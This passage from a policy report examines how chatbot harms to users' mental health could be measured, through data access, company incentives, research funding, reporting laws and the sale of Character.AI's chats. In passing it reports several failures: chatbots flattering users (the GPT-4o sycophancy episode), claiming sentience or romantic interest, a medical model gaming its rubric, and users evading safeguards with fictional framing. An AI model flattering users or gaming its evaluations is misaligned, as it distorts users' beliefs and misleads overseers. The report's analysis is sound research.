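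Lost insight is a strong reason to doubt users' self-reports in psychosis and mania, where it is often part of the illness, but a much weaker one when a user is only attached to an AI. Lonely people usually know they are lonely. Researchers could take these users at their word unless there are signs that AI use is displacing other parts of their lives, such as missed work or fewer visits to friends. Relatives can help identify these signs, but they aren't neutral, since a husband may simply dislike his wife's AI companion.

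The Stanford-led team recommends that general-purpose chatbots not express romantic or platonic interest in users or misrepresent themselves as sentient. It acknowledges that such messages can be harmless in fiction, but points to a participant who started by writing fiction and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of a character. One such case justifies concern, but the study can't show whether a ban would do more good than harm because it included no users who enjoyed these conversations and stayed well.

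Psychiatry has a partial solution called an advance statement. While they are well, patients write down how they want to be treated if they become ill. Chatbot users could similarly choose in advance when a chatbot should stop discussing a belief or suggest calling a particular friend. This would help only people who know they are at risk. In 45% of the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, the raters suspected a first episode of a new mental illness, and many of those people would have had no reason to plan for one.

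## Incentives, access to data and the law

To learn who is at risk of a first episode, researchers would need people's conversations from before they fell ill and their medical records from afterwards. Almost nobody has both, because chatbot companies hold the conversations and health services hold the records.

Health services have long-standing procedures for research on records, and these allowed the Danish team to search 10.7 million notes. Each AI company, however, mostly decides for itself which researchers can access its logs and what they can see. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) on chatbots treats the obstacles to learning about harm as a separate policy concern.

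### Why a company would measure harm, and why it might keep quiet

A company that wants a safer chatbot has to know where the current one fails, and publishing what it finds can also earn trust. OpenAI's disclosure of October 2025 accompanied a retrained model. Anthropic's researchers published their disempowerment study even though it showed a rising rate in conversations with Claude.

Lawsuits add to the pressure on AI companies to test for harms, since a company may have to explain in court why it never tested for a danger. If it did test and acted on the results, it can present that as evidence. By June 2026, parents and vulnerable adults across the US had sued AI companies, including in at least 20 cases over deaths, according to MLex (2026), a news service on regulation. Florida's attorney general had also just sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

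But internal findings can also help plaintiffs. *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms* (Matias and Epps, 2025) cites a District of Columbia court ruling which found that Meta's leaders had pressed internal researchers to "amend their research to limit Meta's potential liability". That case concerned social media, and no court seems to have found the same of a chatbot company. Still, a plaintiff's lawyer would ask for an internal estimate of how many users became delusional.

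The legal risk probably affects both what companies measure and how much. A company can fairly safely publish a bad score for a model's replies, because it can retrain the model and announce a better score, but it can't do the same with an estimate of how many people fell ill. This would fit OpenAI's record. Since October 2025 it has kept publishing test scores but not new estimates of users in distress, though there could be more mundane reasons, such as the work involved.

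AI companies also have financial reasons to please users. In the experiments on sycophancy, people were more willing to return to a chatbot that took their side, and Claude users gave more thumbs up to conversations that might distort their beliefs. OpenAI partly attributed the sycophancy of its April 2025 GPT-4o update to a new training signal based on users' ratings. It withdrew the update within days, so companies can resist the incentive to please users. Heavy use is profitable when it keeps people subscribing or shows them more advertisements, but a subscriber on a flat fee who chats all night costs more to serve than one who asks two questions a week. The Virginia report describes an emerging consensus among scholars that engagement-maximising design is a concern, but finds little evidence yet that particular design features cause harm across a population.

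A company that publishes data on harms to its users risks bad publicity that its silent rivals avoid. After OpenAI published its estimates, headlines reported that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users showed signs of mental health problems. Google, Meta and xAI don't seem to have published comparable figures, so journalists had no basis for similar headlines about them. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaigning organisation, thinks that the companies' internal teams are almost certainly tracking such incidents but have little incentive to share what they find, though it can't confirm this from outside. If every company had to publish on the same day and by the same method, none would be singled out for going first.

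Lawsuits can make some of this material public, because each side can demand documents from the other. Families who sue can face these demands too. Matias and Epps report that, in a case over a California teenager's suicide, OpenAI's lawyers asked for a list of people invited to his memorial and for video of it. Some families will decide not to sue rather than face such requests, so the evidence that emerges in court comes from families who were willing to face them.

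### What outsiders can see

Companies say they share so little data mainly because conversations are private and protecting them is slow and expensive. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot that gives some idea of the work involved. In spring 2026, the company let groups at Stanford and Oxford and the non-profit evaluator METR design their own studies of Claude users, each using roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic believes these are the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

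The researchers used Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, so none of them read a conversation. They wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation, such as what kind of guidance the person asked for, and received only the answer categories and the percentage of conversations in each. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that might help people misuse Claude, but had no other say over the findings. A team at Imperial College London audited the privacy of the data.

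The wording of the questions was a weak point. Anthropic's staff revise their questions over several weeks, but every new dataset for an outsider needed another privacy review, so the partners had to test theirs on WildChat, a public collection of conversations. WildChat conversations are more often casual or creative than conversations with Claude. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's data, and nobody could read the conversations to find out why.

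Anthropic also altered or removed some categories that described how users had got around its safeguards. This affected less than 5% of categories and conversations in each study, and Anthropic told the researchers what it had changed. The loss seems minor for a study of office work, but it could matter more for a study of suicide, where "the user said it was for a story" might be both a way around the safeguards and the most important finding.

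None of the three studies measured harm to health. The Oxford group came closest by studying how people seem to feel while they use Claude. Its early results show that warmth from Claude tends to accompany positive feeling in the user, while refusal or disagreement tends to accompany pushback. Someone in a manic state would also look positive if Claude responded with admiration, so this kind of study needs a measure from outside the conversation. The researchers could survey consenting users and link the answers to their accounts, as OpenAI did in its study of voice mode. Linking to medical records would be harder, but it could start with the same consent form.

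Sample size is another limit. If conversations with severe potential to distort a user's sense of reality are still as rare as in Anthropic's earlier study (0.076%), a sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about 190 of them, which is enough to describe them but too few to compare many kinds of user.

Anthropic found the pilot harder than expected and hasn't decided how far to expand it. Other companies offer researchers less access. The Center for Humane Technology points out that Character.AI and similar companion services don't even provide an API for testing their models.

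In late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside assessors internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, from October, describes giving six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that let OpenAI redact confidential information and ask for delays. Neither arrangement clearly covers users' well-being. METR and Apollo mostly study models' capabilities and whether the models can be controlled. Transluce is the most likely to study users, since it ran the large test with simulated people in crisis, but each of OpenAI's assessors works within an agreed scope. Even an assessor with full access to the logs would not have users' medical records.

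### Who pays for the research

Much of the money set aside for this research comes from AI companies. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million and drew more than 1,000 applications. The company followed it in September 2026 with *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development*. Anthropic has a $5 million programme for tests of how models affect users' well-being. Vota's *$5 Million to Test If AI Chatbots Fail Users in Crisis* (2026) sets out its terms.

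Independent funding exists, but little of it is reserved for measuring harm. The British health charity Wellcome funded work on using AI in mental health care through *Generative AI for anxiety, depression and psychosis*. In *Research on Chatbots and their Usage* (2026), the US National Institutes of Health listed chatbots as a topic of interest and invited studies of adverse outcomes, dependence and long-term use. This is not a funding call, and applicants compete through the usual channels. One participating institute, for child health, warns that its interest doesn't mean it has dedicated funds.

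| Funder and subject | Size of each award | What it pays for | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, mental health | $5,000 to $100,000 | Datasets, scoring rubrics, findings useful for safety work | Closed December 2025 |
| OpenAI, teenagers | Up to $1 million | Effects of AI on ages 13 to 17, and safeguards | Closed October 2026 |
| Anthropic, well-being | Typically $500,000 to $1.5 million | Open-source tests of models | Closed September 2026 |
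| Wellcome, mental health care | Up to £3 million | Using generative AI safely in care | Closed |
| NIH, chatbot use | Depends on the grant | Benefits and harms of chatbots | Topic listed until April 2028 |

Matias and Epps call OpenAI's first programme "grantwashing", meaning token funding for research that can't succeed because the company withholds the necessary data and money. They compare the programme's maximum grant of $100,000 with the US National Institute of Mental Health's median research project grant in 2024, which was $642,918.

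They are right that $100,000 is too little to answer the large questions. A trial able to detect a doubling of a severe outcome from 0.1% to 0.2% needs about 47,000 people, which would leave about $2 per participant. It is less fair to call the small projects doomed, because a team could use that sum to build a good list of the slang that teenagers use for self-harm, which classifiers need. The larger problem is which questions the programme encouraged. OpenAI (2025) listed nine example topics, including grief, stigma and how therapists use AI. None of them covers how often ChatGPT users come to harm, although applicants could propose other topics.

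The programme for teenagers addresses some of these criticisms. Its awards are up to ten times as large, and it invites research on how patterns of use relate to young people's development. Applicants must disclose conflicts of interest, and reviewers consider whether a project would produce trustworthy findings even if those findings were unfavourable to AI companies. But OpenAI's panel chooses the projects, may prefer studies of ChatGPT, and considers how well each project complements the company's own research. Grantees must send OpenAI an update in early 2027, with early findings where appropriate, and a final report later. OpenAI strongly encourages them to publish but doesn't require it, so the company could receive results that are never made public.

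Anthropic's terms are stronger on this point. Grantees must release their tests as open-source resources and disclose the funding, and Anthropic can't veto or delay findings. But the programme funds tests of what models do, which researchers already find the easiest part of the problem to study.

Morrin and Pollak, who co-wrote the study of 185 reports, declare mental health research funding from OpenAI for other work. Morrin and colleagues state that OpenAI had no role in the study. The declaration shows readers where to look for bias, but not whether there is any. For example, 126 of the 185 reports involved ChatGPT, and Morrin and colleagues remark that this may reflect ChatGPT's share of the market. That is the obvious explanation, and an unfunded researcher should have raised it too, though a suspicious reader could see it as lenient towards a funder.

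Funding can also change who takes part in a study. Matias and Epps found in their own research that bereaved families who blame a technology company refuse to talk to scientists who take its money. A company-funded study of severe harm could therefore miss many of the worst cases, even if its researchers are honest.

Terms like Anthropic's protect a researcher's right to publish, but the company still chooses the question. A stronger arrangement would have several companies pay into a fund controlled by an outside body, which would choose the projects. Researchers would register their plans publicly before collecting data, so that anyone could see which studies' results were never reported. Matias and Epps, following a proposal by Alondra Nelson, want AI companies to give 3 to 5% of their research budgets to independent safety science, as the Human Genome Project did for ethical, legal and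 social questions. For a company that spent $10 billion a year on research, 3% would be $300 million, or 150 times the budget of OpenAI's first programme. Even with this money, the fund's researchers would still need access to the companies' logs.

### Agreeing on what to measure

Companies can't report comparable figures until somebody decides what to count. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* reports that at an academy event in January 2026, the psychiatrist John Torous said researchers had neither a list of harms caused by AI nor methods to measure them. He thought deaths by suicide were getting too much attention and less severe but still significant harms too little. The scoping review he co-wrote does list 22 types of harm collected from other people's papers, but nobody has adopted it as a standard. Plenty of questionnaires and tests also exist, but researchers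 haven't agreed on which to use, and they lack evidence that a high score means someone is unwell.

The Center for Humane Technology wants independent organisations to publish scores for how chatbots affect people, including how well they handle a crisis or support human connection. It hopes that companies would compete on these scores as they do on coding tests. Most existing tests use their own definitions and rubrics, so their results can't be combined. The Center is building a prototype and assembling a steering group to work on shared methods. Competition could improve the scores without making users better off, as with the medical model that learned its rubric and gave worse answers.

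In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic says that a good test should state exactly what counts as a failure, cite the evidence for that definition, and penalise needless refusals as well as harmful replies. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic sells a chatbot and so has a commercial interest in how chatbots are tested, which is part of the case for having an independent group set the criteria.

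The most ambitious attempt at one is the AI Psychological Research Coalition. Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, announced the coalition's launch in February under its earlier name, the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition. The psychologist Zak Stein founded it with support from the psychologist Mitch Prinstein and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, the Center for Humane Technology, the Human Change Foundation and Fairplay.

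The coalition held its first conference in Chapel Hill on 19 and 20 October 2026. Participants agreed on seven areas that urgently need research, as SmarterArticles reports:

- mental illness, including crises and deaths
- thinking and learning
- relationships and attachment
- identity and the regulation of emotion
- overreliance and dependence
- how people come to know things
- development in childhood and adolescence

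They also planned shared research infrastructure, a literature review they will keep updating, and help with funding and publicity for research teams and policy groups. This work outlines the subject more than it provides measurements. It doesn't settle, for example, which dependence scale to use or what score should count as a problem.

Some of the coalition's partners have already reached conclusions. Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told the conference, "We are in a public health emergency." Fairplay is working to pass laws on chatbots, and in January it joined more than 70 organisations in releasing a model bill. *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* (Chatterjee, NPR, 2026) lists lawyers and parents among the attendees, including the Social Media Victims Law Center and Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after an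 intense relationship with chatbots on Character.AI. The AI Psychological Research Coalition links research with policy in the title of its *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026), and in its literature review it describes its purpose as bridging research and advocacy.

Campaigners give academics cases and a sense of urgency they would otherwise lack. Like the companies, they also have a stake in the results. A group that has declared an emergency would not welcome a study showing that most heavy users are fine. The same safeguards would help, above all a commitment in advance to publish whatever the research finds.

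The coalition is already collecting stories from people who noticed significant changes after prolonged use of AI. Contributors must be adults, even though several partners are mainly concerned with children. Contributors can stay anonymous, which protects them but will make it difficult to find out what happened to them later or whether they also wrote to the Human Line Project.

### What the law requires

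Laws can oblige companies to report whether or not it suits them. The main duties are these:

| Rule | Who must report | What | To whom | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission orders | Seven named companies | How they measure and limit harm to minors, and how they make money from engagement | The Commission | Within 45 days of receiving orders dated September 2025 |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Number of crisis referrals; procedures for handling suicidal thoughts | Office of Suicide Prevention, which posts the data online | July 2027, then yearly |
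| Oregon SB 1546 | Chatbot operators | Yearly report on crisis interventions | Oregon Health Authority | Law takes effect January 2027 |
| Washington HB 2225 | Operators of companion chatbots | Yearly report on help given to users in crisis | The public | Law takes effect January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents and corrective measures | European Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
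| EU Digital Services Act | Very large online platforms and search engines | Data for research on systemic risks | Approved researchers | October 2025 for non-public data |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, has asked the broadest questions. The FTC says it sent orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI under its power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose. PPC Land dates the orders to 10 September 2025. The FTC wants to know how the companies test for negative effects before and after release, and how they use what people tell their chatbots. Bitdefender's *FTC Demands Answers from AI ‘Companion’ Makers on Kids’ Safety* reports that the FTC also asked for statistics on sensitive conversations involving minors.

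There are no published findings yet. In June 2026 the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex that the companies were cooperating, that data was arriving and that he expected a report "sometime next year". That would be quick, since such studies usually take about five years. The report could show for the first time whether the companies' internal measurements are comparable. But Anthropic wasn't among the recipients, and the questions focus on children and teenagers. In the accounts sent to the Human Line Project, the median age was 35 and only 7% of cases were known to involve minors, so a report about young people could miss much of what is known about delusions.

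California's SB 243 has applied since January 2026. From July 2027, it will also require operators to report each year how many crisis referral notifications they issued and to describe their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). The state will post the data online, and people injured by a violation can sue, according to the bill's summary (California Legislature, *CA SB243*).

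A count of referrals is hard to interpret. Suppose two companies each have a million users. At the first, 1,000 people express suicidal thoughts and the system detects 900 of them. At the second, 3,000 people do and the system also detects 900. If each person detected gets one referral, both companies report 900 referrals, although the first missed 100 people and the second missed 2,100. A third company that shows a hotline number whenever someone mentions feeling sad would report far more referrals than either, and might look the most dangerous.

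An earlier version of the bill would have produced better data. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, operators would have had to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. They would also have had to submit to regular audits by an independent third party. A later analysis by the Legislature shows that the bill by then required operators to report only on referrals and procedures. The audits mattered most, because the number of detections depends on the detector, and a company with a poor one would have reported reassuringly few cases. To be useful, the reports would need the number of users, the number flagged, and an independent estimate of how many flags were false and how many cases the system missed.

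Oregon and Washington followed in March 2026, and both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. Under Oregon's law, operators will report each year to the state health authority on crisis interventions, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026). Washington's law requires annual public reporting on help for users in crisis, according to the law firm BakerHostetler. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, notes that both laws go further than California's by covering engagement optimisation and design. Because the reports centre on crises, they will provide little information about dependence or delusions.

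*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts eleven states that had passed chatbot laws by June 2026. The White House has pushed for federal law to override state rules on AI. This could cancel some of these duties before the first report is due, although in June MLex described such efforts as faltering.

The laws' usefulness also depends on which chatbots they cover. The later California analysis contrasts companion services such as Replika and Character.AI with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, but 68% of the accounts sent to the Human Line Project involved ChatGPT. SB 243 defines a companion chatbot partly by whether it can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. That could arguably include ChatGPT, though a company might dispute it. According to SmarterArticles, a World Health Organization workshop in January 2026 recommended that responses cover all generative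 AI, not only products meant for mental health. The experts there also wanted to track long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence, which none of the state reports would do.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, regulators can require online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give approved researchers data on systemic risks, including serious effects on mental well-being. Matias and Epps wrote in December 2025 that regulators were still deciding whether OpenAI would face these requirements. ChatGPT has enough users, but the Act was written for services that spread posts to the public or search the web, and private conversations with a chatbot don't fit either category. If regulators treated ChatGPT only as a search engine, researchers might get data on its searches but not the conversations in which people fall in love with it.

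The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and to report serious incidents, which include a death or serious harm to health that an AI system led to, directly or indirectly. To report such an incident, a company has to accept that its chatbot may have contributed, which is hard to establish and damaging to admit. It also has to learn of the death, which usually isn't recorded in the chat log. The reports go to officials, not to the public. A companion app that runs on a smaller model may not be subject to these duties. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act names four risks for developers to assess in every case. Users' mental health isn't one of them, and the closest is harmful manipulation.

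### Character.AI's chats

Wider access for researchers would also let more strangers read, or at least process, what people told a chatbot in private. This privacy concern became concrete when Character.AI, which had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported. Its users' conversations were among the things it could sell. In November, 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of the chats, according to TechSpot. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The buyer will receive user data, except the accounts and data of people under 18.

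Character.AI's conversation logs would be very useful to researchers. Studies of delusional conversations lack a comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, and the logs must include many such users. The logs would also show how teenagers talked to companions over months, on a service that never offered researchers access.

The attorneys general still have a strong case. People wrote to Character.AI's characters about sex, self-harm and their families without considering that the company might fail and its records change hands. Removing names wouldn't be enough to hide their identities. A buyer may also have its own commercial uses for the data, and users did not consent to a study in their original agreement with Character.AI.

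Keeping minors' data from the buyer protects the people who most need protection, but it may also put the evidence about them out of reach. The company's announcement does not specify what will happen to that data. Courts can order a company to preserve records relevant to a lawsuit, but this would save only a few families' logs, for their lawyers to use.

A court could instead place a copy with an independent custodian for a limited time. The custodian would contact former users, and the parents of those still under 18, and delete the conversations of everyone who refused or didn't answer. Researchers would work on the rest in a secure environment. As with every collection of donated logs, the people who agreed would not be typical. But before deleting anything, the custodian could measure how far their ages and hours of use differed from everyone else's. That would mean processing some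 data about people who never agreed, even if only to produce totals, and a court would have to decide whether the knowledge justified this.
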